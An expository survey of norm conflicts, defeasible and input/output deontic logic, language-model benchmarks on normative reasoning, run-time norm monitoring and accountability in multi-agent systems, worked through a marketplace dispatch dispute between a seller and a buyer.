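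Olson and colleagues go further and call specificity a "red herring". Their argument depends on how norms extend from one act to another. A duty extends to more general acts, so anyone who must help cook must help, while a ban extends to more specific acts, so anyone who must not cook must not cook vegetables. Suppose the woman tells her brother that he must cook on Monday and that he must not cook vegetables. Olson and colleagues argue that these norms do not conflict, because he can do his duty by cooking something else, whereas most people would say that the specific ban limits the general duty.

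Genuine conflicts remain when a general ban covers something more specific that an agent has a duty to do. Olson and colleagues prove that the outcome in their system then depends on the order of the two norms. A duty that comes second creates an exception to the ban, which otherwise stays in force, whereas a ban that comes second removes the duty completely. In the power bank case, the March deadline would therefore be an exception to the January hold, so B would win.

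This works well for one person whose wishes change over time, which is the case they have in mind, but less well for a rulebook. If the board adopted both rules about fingers and asparagus on the same day, nobody could use the date to choose between them, yet a guest would still know what to do. The latest statement is also not always the best guide to what a person wants. In the 2026 paper, Karli says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children and later says "Do not share my medical records." Olson and colleagues conclude that the agent may no longer tell the children. Karli might have meant that, or she might have assumed that the exception for her children still applied.

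Giving priority to the hold can also leave S without a deadline. If the hold displaces the late-dispatch norm, S could keep the power bank for a month without violating anything. Joyce discusses a milder method called curtailment, where one norm supersedes another without eliminating it. For instance, the marketplace could let the hold suspend the deadline and require dispatch within a few hours of the hold ending. Without a rule like this, B's better argument may be that S delayed unnecessarily after hour 50.

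### Defeasible rules

A defeasible rule gives a conclusion that holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, the marketplace could write:

- deadline: paid ⇒ [O] dispatch by hour 48
- hold: paid, battery ⇒ [O] not dispatch before hour 50
- hold > deadline

The last line is part of what *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) calls the superiority relation. This relation matters only when two conflicting rules both apply, as they do here. Because the hold ranks higher, the software can prove that S had to wait, but not that S had to dispatch by hour 48.

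If the marketplace omitted the last line, neither rule could defeat the other, so the software could prove neither a duty to wait nor a duty to dispatch. B's charge would then fail because B could not prove the obligation that S is accused of breaking. Whoever brings a charge therefore needs a ranking as well as a rule, and the other side can contest either.

How designers record a ranking affects how easy it is to contest. *LOGicalThought* (2025) has a language model generate labelled rules with explicit override statements, so that a rule about penguins overrides a general rule that birds eat worms. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) instead builds the ranking into the weaker norm. The deadline's condition would become "paid, and not known to be a battery order", so that only the hold applies to the power bank. This is compact, but B can no longer see that anyone ranked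 the two norms, or why.

The words "not known to be" also matter because the software treats a condition as false unless it can prove the condition true. If the product record omits the battery, the deadline applies and S appears to be late. S would then need to correct the record before it could argue about priority.

Some of the rules in a conflict may be unwritten. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) discusses a data-protection provision that permits processing sensitive personal data only under certain conditions. Software that encoded only this provision would contain a permission but no ban. The system's designers therefore added an implicit rule that such processing is forbidden, and another rule that only the permission counts when both apply. They recommend that legal experts help identify these unwritten rules.

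A system also needs a default for cases where nobody has stated a norm. One such default is weak permission, which allows any act that no norm forbids. Olson and colleagues (2026) contrast it with prohibitive closure, which treats every act as forbidden unless a norm permits it. They recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts like sharing a user's information, and weak permission for simple acts like walking. Under prohibitive closure, an agent accused of sharing data must itself cite a norm that permits it.

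The line between a rule and its exception is also partly a drafting choice. *PYTHEN* (2026), a framework for legal reasoning in Python, describes it as a way of organising issues and fact-finding rather than an absolute distinction. The marketplace could write "battery orders must wait 50 hours" as an exception to the deadline, or write the deadline for "orders without batteries". The duties would be the same, but under the first version S would presumably have to prove that the order contained a battery, while under the second B would presumably have to prove that it did not.

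### Input/output logic

Standard deontic logic cannot describe S's position, because one of its axioms rules out conflicting obligations. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) identify a deeper limitation, which is that the logic represents the obligations that hold in a situation but not the norms that produced them.

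Input/output logic represents each norm as a pair, with a condition first and a consequence second. Facts go in and obligations come out. Suppose the marketplace also requires sellers to send a receipt:

- (paid, dispatch by hour 48)
- (battery, no dispatch before hour 50)
- (paid, send a receipt)

B has paid, and the order contains a battery. Without any restriction, all three obligations follow, and the first two contradict each other. The logic therefore requires the output to be consistent. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) describes how this works. The software looks for the largest sets of norms whose combined output is consistent. The two sets here are the deadline with the receipt and the hold with the receipt.

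A reasoner can then draw conclusions in two ways. A cautious reasoner accepts only obligations that have the same support in every set, so it concludes that S must send a receipt and leaves the dispatch question open. A bolder reasoner accepts any obligation that follows from at least one set, so S and B both have defensible positions, but neither wins. A priority rule decides between the sets. Ranking norms by authority or by date selects the set with the deadline, while ranking them by how specific their conditions are selects the set with the hold.

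S must send a receipt however the marketplace ranks the other two norms, so B cannot use the conflict to cast doubt on that duty.

The same method deals with duties after a breach. If S has already missed a deadline, the software can add the constraint that obligations must be consistent with that fact. This removes the duty to be on time and any duty to confirm on-time dispatch, leaving only what S should do now. A monitor that checked only this output would miss the violation, so the institution has to record it separately.

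### Explaining why the other norm did not apply

Suppose the marketplace decides for S and tells B that battery orders must wait 50 hours. That is true, but B already knew that S had waited and wants to know why the 48-hour deadline didn't apply. Van Berkel and Straßer call answers to such questions deontic explanations. They focus on questions of the form "why this duty, despite that one?" In one of their examples, a driver asks why she may overtake on the left although she must drive on the right. A good answer says that she has permission and that this permission is an exception to the general duty.

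They list four things that a successful explanation must contain. In B's case these would be:

1. An argument that S had to wait, with replies to every objection. The order contained a battery, and the hold covers such orders.
2. An argument that S had to dispatch by hour 48, and a demonstration that the two duties are incompatible.
3. An argument that defeats the second duty, again with replies to every objection. The marketplace gives priority to the norm with the narrower condition.
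4. A demonstration that the replies in the first and third parts are compatible with each other.

The fourth requirement prevents an institution from contradicting itself between parts of the explanation. For example, the marketplace could not treat the power bank as a battery order when it applies the hold and as an ordinary order when it ranks the norms. To find the possible objections, van Berkel and Straßer use an argumentation framework, a set of arguments and the attacks between them.

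An explanation in this form is much more useful to someone preparing a challenge than a statement of the norm that prevailed. B can dispute the facts by denying that the power bank contained a lithium battery. B can also argue that the marketplace should have ranked the norms by date, or point to an earlier case in which it did. If the marketplace cannot supply the third part, it may never have considered the deadline, which would be a good ground for a review.

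If the decision went the other way, S could use the same form of question to ask why it owes $20 despite the hold. An answer that mentioned only the payment, the deadline and the time of dispatch would be accurate but would not address S's defence.

### Tests of language models

A language model that acts as a seller or decides disputes has to work through these conflicts in ordinary language. Researchers have tested the skills this requires, but mostly one at a time.

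The most basic skill is working out what follows from a single norm. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 640 problems with one premise, such as whether "It is mandatory not to litter" follows from "You are not permitted to litter", and 480 problems with two. GPT-4o did best. With worked examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 97% of the one-premise problems and 92% of the two-premise problems. Without them, it scored 84% and 78%. The models date from 2024 and the scores are out of date, but the mistakes are still worth knowing about.

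GPT-4o had particular trouble with the invalid inference from "first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" to "Mia need not submit assignments". Another norm may still require her to. An arbiter that made this mistake would acquit S of every charge once it found that one norm did not apply to S. On the one-premise problems without worked examples, GPT-4o also scored lower when the content contradicted common sense (72%) than when it was plausible (94%), although the logic was the same.

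Some of the apparent errors were reasonable. Models were supposed to infer a permission from an obligation. In one problem, they had to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health." GPT-4o answered no because "can choose to" suggests the act is optional, and many people would agree.

Real rulebooks are longer and less tidy. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks from US tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task supplies the rules and the facts. A model either answers directly or writes a program in the logic-programming language Prolog for a solver to run. The paper tests models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on small subsets selected for difficulty.

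OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the 35 hardest tax calculations, with 44%. It solved 91% of the hard baggage problems when its prompt included worked examples, but only 19% when it had to write the program without them. These cases are deliberately difficult and newer models have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do on an average dispute. The large effect of the examples matters more in practice, because two institutions could use the same model on the same rules and get very different results.

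Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in programs for problems that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. With worked examples, the errors in four of the task types were:

| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Yes/no claims about tax | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| Baggage fees | – | – | 100% | – |
| Housing law | 97% | – | – | 3% |

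The mistakes to look for on appeal therefore differ by field. In a tax case it is worth checking whether the model recorded the person's filing status correctly, whereas in a housing case the model is more likely to have applied the wrong provision. The classification has no separate category for exceptions or priorities, so a case where the model applied a general rule and ignored an exception would probably count under "wrong rule". The figures don't show how often that happened.

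In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on problems containing exceptions to exceptions. In the marketplace, an example would be a 48-hour deadline that doesn't apply to orders containing a battery unless staff have already cleared the batch. The researchers work at Aethis, which is developing a rule engine as an alternative to such models, so they have an interest in the result. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 problems about an invented spacecraft-certification law. The researchers then ran the seven failed problems ten times each and got no correct answers, so asking again, as a person might on appeal, would not have helped.

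Every error in that first round was a wrongful rejection of a person or claim that qualified under an exception. Prompting the model to check each exemption separately reduced these rejections from seven to four, but it also produced 20 wrongful approvals, and overall accuracy fell to 65%. The leading models got all 43 problems right on simpler rules, which had alternative routes to eligibility and no nested exceptions.

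When Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test in April, the error rate had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance problems similarly rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt. The company's own engine scored 100% throughout, which shows only that it applied the benchmark's formal rules consistently. An engine with a badly written rule would be just as consistent. The change between March and April matters more for disputes, because an agent that lost a case in March might be unable to reproduce the error in April. The institution should therefore keep the original output and, if the provider discloses it, the exact model version.

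None of the three tests requires a model to choose between conflicting norms by authority or date. The exceptions in *Confidently Wrong* come closest, but the text states which rule overrides which. A marketplace that wanted a model to decide the power-bank case would have to write down its own ranking and test the model on cases where the three principles conflict.

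## How is it established that an agent broke a norm?

After the marketplace has written and ranked its norms, it has to find out what sellers do. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) distinguishes checks that designers make before a system runs from checks during or after the run. Checking in advance requires a formal specification of the agent. An open marketplace has no such specification for agents that outsiders built, so it has to judge S by its visible behaviour.

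That limits which norms the marketplace can monitor. It can observe whether S dispatched a parcel, but it would need access to S's internal state to check a norm about how S reasons, such as a ban on planning to deceive buyers. Other norms concern observable facts but take too much computation to check.

### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor compares events with norms while the agents are acting. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give a short procedure for an obligation with a deadline. The monitor goes through the states of the system in order and keeps one yes/no flag, which shows whether the norm has detached. For one of S's orders, it would work like this:

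1. The flag starts at "no".
2. At each new state, the monitor checks whether B's payment has just come in. If so, it sets the flag to "yes".
3. While the flag is at "yes", the monitor checks whether the deadline has arrived without a dispatch. If so, it reports a violation.
4. If S has dispatched the order, the monitor sets the flag back to "no".

The flag stays at "yes" even if the condition that set it no longer holds. For example, if a norm applied to items in stock, S could not escape its duty to one buyer by selling its last item to another.

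For a prohibition, the act and the deadline swap roles. Under the safety hold on battery orders, the monitor reports a violation if S dispatches while the flag is "yes", and the flag returns to "no" at hour 50.

The procedure also treats a parcel that leaves exactly at the deadline, hour 48, as on time, whereas Custard, the norm language with database queries, would treat it as late. Two monitors could therefore disagree about such a parcel even though both have the right time and their designers started from the same sentence.

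In the system that Akinkunmi and Babalola propose, a report of a violation identifies both the norm and the situation in which the agent broke it. For example, S would be told that the late-dispatch norm required it to dispatch a particular order within 48 hours of B's payment on Monday at 9am. S could then check each detail against its own records. If S were told only that a violation had occurred, it would have very little to answer.

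The monitor also needs to record the right kind of event. Akinkunmi and Babalola discuss a robot that must start sweeping within five minutes of the snow stopping. Some formalisms treat every action as instantaneous, so they can record when the robot started and stopped but not the sweeping as a whole. If the norm is meant to get the path cleared, a monitor that logs only the start would count the robot as compliant even if it swept one metre and stopped.

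### Errors of fact and errors of application

A monitor can make an error of fact, where it is wrong about what happened, or an error of application, where it is right about what happened but wrong about whether the norm applies.

Suppose S hands a parcel to the carrier at hour 47.5, but the clock in the carrier's scanner is an hour fast. The log shows hour 48.5, and the monitor accuses S of late dispatch. This is an error of fact, and S can correct it with a receipt that shows the right time.

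Now suppose S leaves the parcel in the carrier's locker at hour 47 and a driver collects it at hour 49. Every time in the log is accurate, but the monitor counts only the collection as dispatch. If leaving a parcel in the locker should count, then counting only the collection is an error of application. A receipt would not help S, because nobody disputes the times. S needs the marketplace's definition of dispatch, or an earlier case in which the marketplace accepted leaving a parcel in a locker as dispatch.

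The two errors also affect different sellers. A fast clock leads to false charges against sellers whose parcels went through that scanner, while a wrong definition affects every seller who uses lockers, until somebody changes the rule.

Errors of fact and errors of application are harder to separate when a monitor starts from raw data. Dastani and colleagues describe surveillance software that first picks out short activities in video, such as a person walking or standing still, and then combines them into longer ones, such as leaving an object unattended. The software might fail to detect a woman sitting next to her suitcase, which is an error of fact. Or it might detect her but treat the suitcase as unattended once she is two metres away, which is arguably an error of application. If the report gave only the conclusion, "unattended object", she could not tell which error to contest.

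Some monitors treat disagreement between their sources as an event to detect. In another example from Dastani and colleagues, city transport software receives data from buses and from sensors at road junctions, and checks, among other things, for conflicting information about congestion. The marketplace could similarly compare the carrier's scans with the sellers' own dispatch records. If they differ by an hour, it would be sensible to ask S for a receipt before charging it.

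### When a monitor cannot observe everything

Even a monitor whose data are all accurate may not have enough of them. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out which violations such a monitor can detect. They call a complete history of the system a run, and treat a norm as the set of runs that it allows. After observing what it can, the monitor is left with a set of runs that might have happened. It then has three possible results:

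- If every run in the set breaks the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
- If every run in the set complies, it reports compliance.
- If some comply and others don't, it leaves the question open.

A monitor is *sound* for a norm if every violation it reports really happened, and *complete* if it reports every violation that happens. A *sufficient* monitor is both.

Bulling and colleagues give the example of two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. One monitor checks only that whenever the left-hand car is through, the right-hand car is through too. If the left-hand car gets through first, it must have failed to give way, so the monitor reports a violation.

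But suppose both cars enter at the same time, squeeze past each other and leave at the same time. The left-hand driver has violated the norm, but the monitor cannot distinguish this run from one in which he waited his turn. Its result is therefore inconclusive, and it misses the violation.

In the example, Bulling and colleagues assume that cars can wait or move forward but never reverse. If a car does reverse, the monitor can report a driver who did nothing wrong. Suppose the right-hand car goes through first, the left-hand car follows, and the right-hand car then reverses onto the narrow stretch. The monitor now detects that the left-hand car is through and the right-hand car is not. If cars never reversed, this could happen only after a violation, so the monitor reports the left-hand driver.

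Missed violations and false charges have different causes. The monitor reports a violation only when every run it has not ruled out is a violation, so it cannot make a false charge while the actual run is among them. Gaps in what it observes can therefore only make it miss violations. It makes a false charge only if it has ruled out the actual run, because a sensor gave a wrong reading or the designer did not foresee something like a reversing car. An accused agent should therefore ask which possibilities the monitor excluded, and why.

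Combining monitors can catch more violations. Bulling and colleagues replace the single road monitor with three, all observing the moment the left-hand car enters the narrow stretch. One detects when the other car is still waiting, another when it is already on the stretch, and the third when it enters at the same time. Each misses some violations, but together they catch every one.

Monitors that cannot detect any violations alone can be sufficient together. Suppose a seller must either refund or replace a faulty item, but not both. The payment system records refunds and the warehouse records replacements. The payment records don't show whether a seller who paid a refund also sent a replacement, and the warehouse records don't show whether a seller who sent a replacement also paid a refund. With both records, the marketplace can identify every violation. A single monitor that reported only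 whether the seller had done both would be worse, because it could not distinguish a seller who did neither from one who complied.

Bulling and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a monitor or combination of monitors suffices is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient method is known for the general case. A designer can check this for two cars on a road, but may not be able to for a whole marketplace.

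A monitor can sometimes infer an event that it did not observe. If B's parcel arrives on Tuesday, S must have dispatched it by then, even if nobody scanned it. Inferences like this can clear an agent or show that it broke a norm, but each depends on an assumption that the other side should be able to question.

### Replacing a norm with one that a monitor can check

Better monitoring costs money, and some facts cannot be monitored however much an institution spends. Alechina and colleagues therefore suggest changing the norm to fit what the monitor can detect. In their example, a road has a limit of 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it catches the violation at 80 but cannot distinguish a car at 70, which is also violating the norm, from a car at 60.

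The closest norm that this camera can check is a ban on driving at 80. Every driver who violates this ban also violates the original norm, so the camera never flags a driver who kept to the limit. However, it misses drivers who break the limit by driving at 70.

Alechina and colleagues give a general method for finding such a substitute. It replaces each part of the norm with the nearest description that the monitor can check, and it resolves every doubt in favour of the accused:

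| Part of the norm | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Holds only if it certainly holds | Holds only if it certainly holds |
| Act | Anything that might be the required act counts | Only what is certainly the forbidden act counts |
| Deadline | Arrives only when it certainly has | Arrives as soon as it might have |

Any other substitute that avoids false charges provably misses at least as many violations as this one. Computing this substitute can take time exponential in the size of the norm, and a better algorithm is unlikely to change that because the problem itself has been proved hard.

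When there is a choice of monitoring equipment, different equipment leads to a different substitute for the original norm. On a long motorway, a few accurate cameras in effect ban speeding only near a camera. Many cheap cameras cover more of the road, but they are less accurate, so the limit they can enforce has to be higher.

Suppose the marketplace learns of a dispatch only when the carrier scans the parcel at its depot, up to 6 hours after the seller, S, hands it over. A scan at hour 52 doesn't show that S missed the 48-hour deadline, because S may have handed the parcel over at hour 46. Only a scan after hour 54 proves that S was late. The substitute norm is therefore "the carrier must scan the parcel by hour 54".

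The guarantee against false charges depends on the assumption about the 6 hours. If a driver leaves a parcel in his van overnight, S can hand it over at hour 40 and still face a charge. Alechina and colleagues' proof likewise relies on assumptions that link what the monitor observes to what the norm is about. An accused agent can contest the charge by showing that one of these assumptions was false in its case.

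Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide whether to comply. Publishing the substitute is fair to sellers in this sense, but S then learns that it can safely be a few hours late. Publishing it also leaves open what the marketplace owes B. If B has a photograph of S handing over the parcel at hour 50, it would be odd to reject B's claim because the depot's scanner could not have detected the delay. The marketplace could use the substitute to decide when to bring a charge automatically, and the original norm to decide disputes in which somebody has better evidence.

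An institution can also choose what to monitor without changing its norms. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a monitor that selects which resources to deploy, because observing everything would take too many, and uses the resulting incomplete information to check compliance. The number of charges against a seller would then partly reflect how closely the monitor watched it. S could reasonably raise this if the marketplace compared S's record with that of an unmonitored seller.

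### The glass box

The monitors described so far check conduct against norms that are already fairly concrete. Many organisations start with something vaguer, such as a promise that their system is fair. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to turn a value like fairness into something a monitor can check, even if the system is a black box. It surrounds the system with a "glass box" of explicit norms about what may go in and what may come out.

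The approach has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people decide what a value means in a particular context, turn it into norms, and turn the norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. In one example, a bank wants its system for deciding on mortgages to respect privacy. After discussion, the people involved might agree that, from the customer's point of view, revealing only information the tax agency already has counts as respecting her privacy. The requirement is then that only such data may enter the system. In the observation stage, a monitor checks whether the requirement holds.

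Fairness needs more interpretation. Aler Tubella and colleagues mention fairness between the bank and the customer, between customers, and over time, so that the bank does not drastically change its policy without warning. Some of these are harder to monitor than others. If the bank promises a mortgage to everyone whose request is small enough relative to their finances, a monitor can check each decision separately. To check that similar applicants get the same treatment, the monitor needs data about many applicants over a period and a definition of "similar".

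A requirement can be easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. A bank could train a neural network on its past decisions so that the network treats new applicants much as the bank treated earlier ones. Showing that no decision differs from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage would be much harder.

The glass box may also block many acceptable decisions if it is too rough, or prevent the system from adapting if it is too specific. Checking only inputs and outputs can also miss private information that a system infers from permitted data. For example, the system might infer an illness from a pattern of expenses, and a monitor that checked only the types of data going in would not detect this.

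The main advantage for someone contesting a decision is that the interpretation is written down. A refused applicant can accept that the bank met its own requirement and still argue that the requirement is a poor interpretation of fairness. She could not make that argument if the bank had published only the word "fairness".

Writing the interpretation down can also make mistakes more convincing. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) presents a different framework, also called Glassbox, that places an explicit network of probabilities alongside a language model. Mistakes in how people govern that network spread unnoticed through the rest of the system. Because the resulting records are structured and auditable, institutions may give them more authority than a language model's plain output, which makes such mistakes more serious. The same structure also lets people examine, challenge and correct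 the network.

### Language models as monitors

A monitor built on a language model could read norms in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate them into formal rules first. An early pilot, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024), tested how well three models detected violations in a list of events.

The team generated 80 stories about a family of four at home. Each consisted of 6 to 30 short events, such as "Emily moved the tomato to the white crate", with some irrelevant ones mixed in, such as a cat meowing. The models received ten norms with each story and had to say whether each norm had been violated, with "cannot be determined" as a third option. Nine computer science students and recent graduates supplied the reference answers, three to a story, and the majority decided. The models' accuracy was:

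| Model | All norms | Prohibitions | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| Mixtral | 81% | 87% | 74% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 69% | 48% |

The 86% figure makes ChatGPT-4 look like a better monitor than it was. It missed 51% of the violations the human judges found, and it reported a violation in 4% of the cases where they found none. Together, these figures imply that only about a fifth of the 800 judgements involved a violation, so a program that never reported one would have scored nearly 80%.

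Accuracy also varied a lot between norms. ChatGPT-4 was right every time about the ban on entering an occupied bathroom, but only 63% of the time about keeping fruit and vegetables other than bananas in the refrigerator. He and colleagues suggest that the refrigerator norm may have conflicted with what the models had learned about ordinary kitchens, where people don't refrigerate everything. If that is right, the models were partly judging the family by other people's habits, and an accused agent could fairly object to that.

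All three models did worse on obligations than on prohibitions. He et al. think that prohibitions may be more common in the text the models learned from. Broken obligations may also be harder to notice because, unlike broken prohibitions, they don't appear as events in the list. One norm required the person closest to a ringing phone to pick it up. To find a violation, a model had to keep track of where everyone was and notice that nobody had answered. ChatGPT-4 scored 70% on that norm.

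Some mistakes came from missing information. One norm banned fruit and vegetables containing citric acid from the house, so a judge had to know whether beetroot contains any. The models also had no floor plan, and Llama 2 sometimes wrongly assumed that rooms such as the kitchen had crawl spaces, which the children were not allowed to enter. A careful monitor would often have to leave such questions open. But the human judges never answered "cannot be determined", so He and colleagues counted that answer from a model as "no violation". The test therefore gave models no credit for correctly recognising that they did not know.

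The models in the pilot are several generations old, and the researchers gave them no worked examples, so current models may do much better. DeonticBench, the more recent test of language models on legal rules, doesn't show whether they would, because it supplies the facts of each case, whereas a monitor has to extract them from a log.

The models in the pilot also had to do less than a real charge would require. They had to decide whether somebody had broken a norm but not who had broken it, and a marketplace needs to know which seller to charge with the violation.

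### Why most charges can be false

A monitor can be right about nearly every act it checks and still be wrong about most of the agents it charges. Suppose sellers carry out 10,000 acts in a month and 1% of them, or 100, are violations. The monitor is right 95% of the time, both about violations and about acts that comply:

| | Charged | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
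| Compliant acts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 95 of the 100 violations. But it also wrongly charges 5% of the 9,900 compliant acts, which adds 495 false charges. Only about 16% of its 590 charges are true. If each charge costs a seller $20, the marketplace collects $1,900 from sellers who broke the norm and $9,900 from sellers who did not.

This happens because violations are rare. In He and colleagues' stories, where about a fifth of the judgements involved a violation, roughly three in four of ChatGPT-4's charges were correct. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of judgements involved a violation, it would make 49 true charges for every 396 false ones, so only about one in nine would be correct. An institution that tests a monitor on cases where violations are common will therefore greatly overestimate how reliable the monitor's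 charges are in practice.

The marketplace could try to build a better monitor, but the monitor's error rate on compliant acts would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for even half of the charges to be true while it still caught 95 violations. The marketplace could also use a substitute norm that resolves doubts in the sellers' favour, if it can accept that more late parcels go unpunished.

A second review of each charge can remove most of the false ones. Suppose a reviewer who is also right 95% of the time examines all 590 charges, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. About 90 true charges and 25 false ones would remain, so nearly four in five would be correct. But if the reviewer reads the same log with the same fast clock, their mistakes will overlap and most of the false charges will remain. The accused seller often has different evidence, such as a receipt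 from the carrier, and should be able to submit it to challenge the charge before the marketplace takes the money.

The right to contest a charge helps only the sellers who use it. If half of the 495 wrongly charged sellers contest and the same reviewer hears their cases, about 260 false charges will still stand, nearly all because nobody contested them. Many sellers may decide that $20 isn't worth the trouble. When a challenge reveals a cause that other cases share, such as a fast clock or a wrong definition of dispatch, the marketplace should also correct the uncontested charges that resulted from it.

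## Who can demand an account, and what must the agent be able to show?

A monitor can establish that seller S dispatched a parcel at hour 52, but usually not why. Buyer B may want to know the reason before bringing a charge, and the marketplace may need it to decide whether S has an excuse. An account is an agent's report of its conduct and reasons, given when it is asked to answer for them. Not everyone is entitled to one. A stranger has no claim to hear about B's parcel, and B has no general claim to know how S treats other customers.

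Accountability is the relation that gives someone this entitlement, though researchers use the word loosely. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it. Staffan Lindberg distilled a more manageable definition from the social-science literature. As *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) summarises it, accountability requires:

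- an account-giver, here S
- a domain that the account covers, here the dispatch of B's order
- an account-taker, here B
- the account-taker's right to demand information and an explanation or justification
- the account-taker's right to sanction an account-giver who fails to provide them.

Definitions differ on what the account-taker may sanction. Some allow sanctions only for a failure to answer, while others also allow them for what the answer reveals. If S openly admits that it forgot the order, it has done all that the narrower definitions require, even though B's parcel is still late.

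Researchers also disagree about whether software can be an account-taker. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) restricts the role to natural and legal persons. A technical system may monitor and correct another, but has no legal standing. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to demand accounts as well as give them. The marketplace could satisfy both views by letting B's agent ask the questions and examine the answers, while reserving the right to an answer for the person who paid.

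### Information, debate and judgment

Cranefield and Oren divide an inquiry into three phases, following the public-administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did. In the debate phase, the account-taker assesses the report and asks for more, and the account-giver defends its conduct. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

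The account-taker first has to decide whether to ask for an account at all. Suppose a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger has nothing to complain about, even though 20 was possible. If it takes 31, she could demand an explanation, but she would probably bother only if she had missed her flight. Cranefield and Oren conclude that an inquiry should start when performance falls below an acceptable level, not whenever it falls short of the best possible.

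They illustrate the phases with an invented earthquake. A human operator supervises robots from several countries. One robot is carrying supplies to injured people along a narrow route, where it blocks a rescue robot. The rescue is more important, so the supply robot agrees to take a detour. On the detour it meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies are several hours late, and the condition of the injured gets much worse.

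The operator asks the supply robot for an account and receives its planned path. She asks why it didn't take the direct route, and it answers that the rescue robot was in the way. She asks the rescue robot why it was there and accepts its answer that it was on a high-priority rescue. She then asks why the supply robot didn't request a special mapping flight before its detour. It answers that a norm allows such requests only for important missions, and only if the latest map is at least a day old. The mission was important enough, but the map was two hours old.

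The supply robot had therefore complied with its norms, so a monitor that only looked for violations would have reported nothing. The inquiry revealed a problem with the norm itself. The operator lowered the age limit for maps to one hour during earthquakes and sent a large drone with the urgent supplies.

The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. Her supervisor then holds her to account, finds that she never consulted a maintenance technician, and introduces a norm that requires such consultation. An account-taker can thus be an account-giver to somebody else. This is a useful safeguard because an account-taker's power to change norms after an inquiry can also do harm.

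The scenario also shows how accountability differs from transparency. If the robots had only published their logs, the operator could have read about the detour but might not have learned about the norm. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox, who calls the power to demand answers a soft form of accountability. The hard form also includes the power to impose sanctions or provide compensation. B has only the soft form if S must reply to B's questions but nobody can act on the replies.

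### Three views of where accountability comes from

Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh base accountability on norms between principals. In *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), they call their conception "purely normative" because it concerns what the parties may expect of each other, not how anyone traces or punishes an act. They develop it in a later article, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*. An account-taker has standing, or a right to complain, if the organisation recognises its expectation as legitimate. For example, a group may have the habit that the last person out of a meeting room switches off the lights. Once the group declares this a requirement, whoever leaves last is accountable for the lights.

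Chopra and Singh's main example is a 501-bed hospital where an earlier study had found conflicts over moving patients between departments. Patients from the emergency department often arrived with incomplete lab work, but the nurse in charge of the emergency department did not think it was the department's job to make sure that patients were well looked after. Chopra and Singh would have the department make a commitment to each patient to complete the lab work. Because the department may be overworked, they would also have the hospital give employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. An employee who expects to fail could then decline beforehand instead of making excuses afterwards. The redesign is only a proposal. It would make clear who has to answer for such problems, though Chopra and Singh don't claim that it would prevent them.

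Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio and their co-authors at the University of Turin build accountability into the way an agent joins an organisation. They start from a weakness in JaCaMo, a widely used platform for programming multi-agent systems. An agent could take on a role and later receive a goal it had no plan for achieving. When it failed, it was hard to blame either the agent, which had never agreed to the goal, or the organisation, which could not know what the agent was able to do.

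Their solution is a protocol called ADOPT, which Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, set out in detail. An agent learns what powers a role carries before it applies for the role, and it answers only for goals that it has explicitly accepted. Suppose the marketplace wants S to dispatch an order:

1. The marketplace asks S to take on the goal.
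2. S refuses, or proposes to do it on condition that the marketplace supplies a shipping label.
3. The marketplace rejects or accepts the condition.
4. If it accepts, it formally requests the dispatch, and S agrees.
5. The marketplace now has a commitment to supply the label, and S has a commitment to dispatch the order once it has the label.

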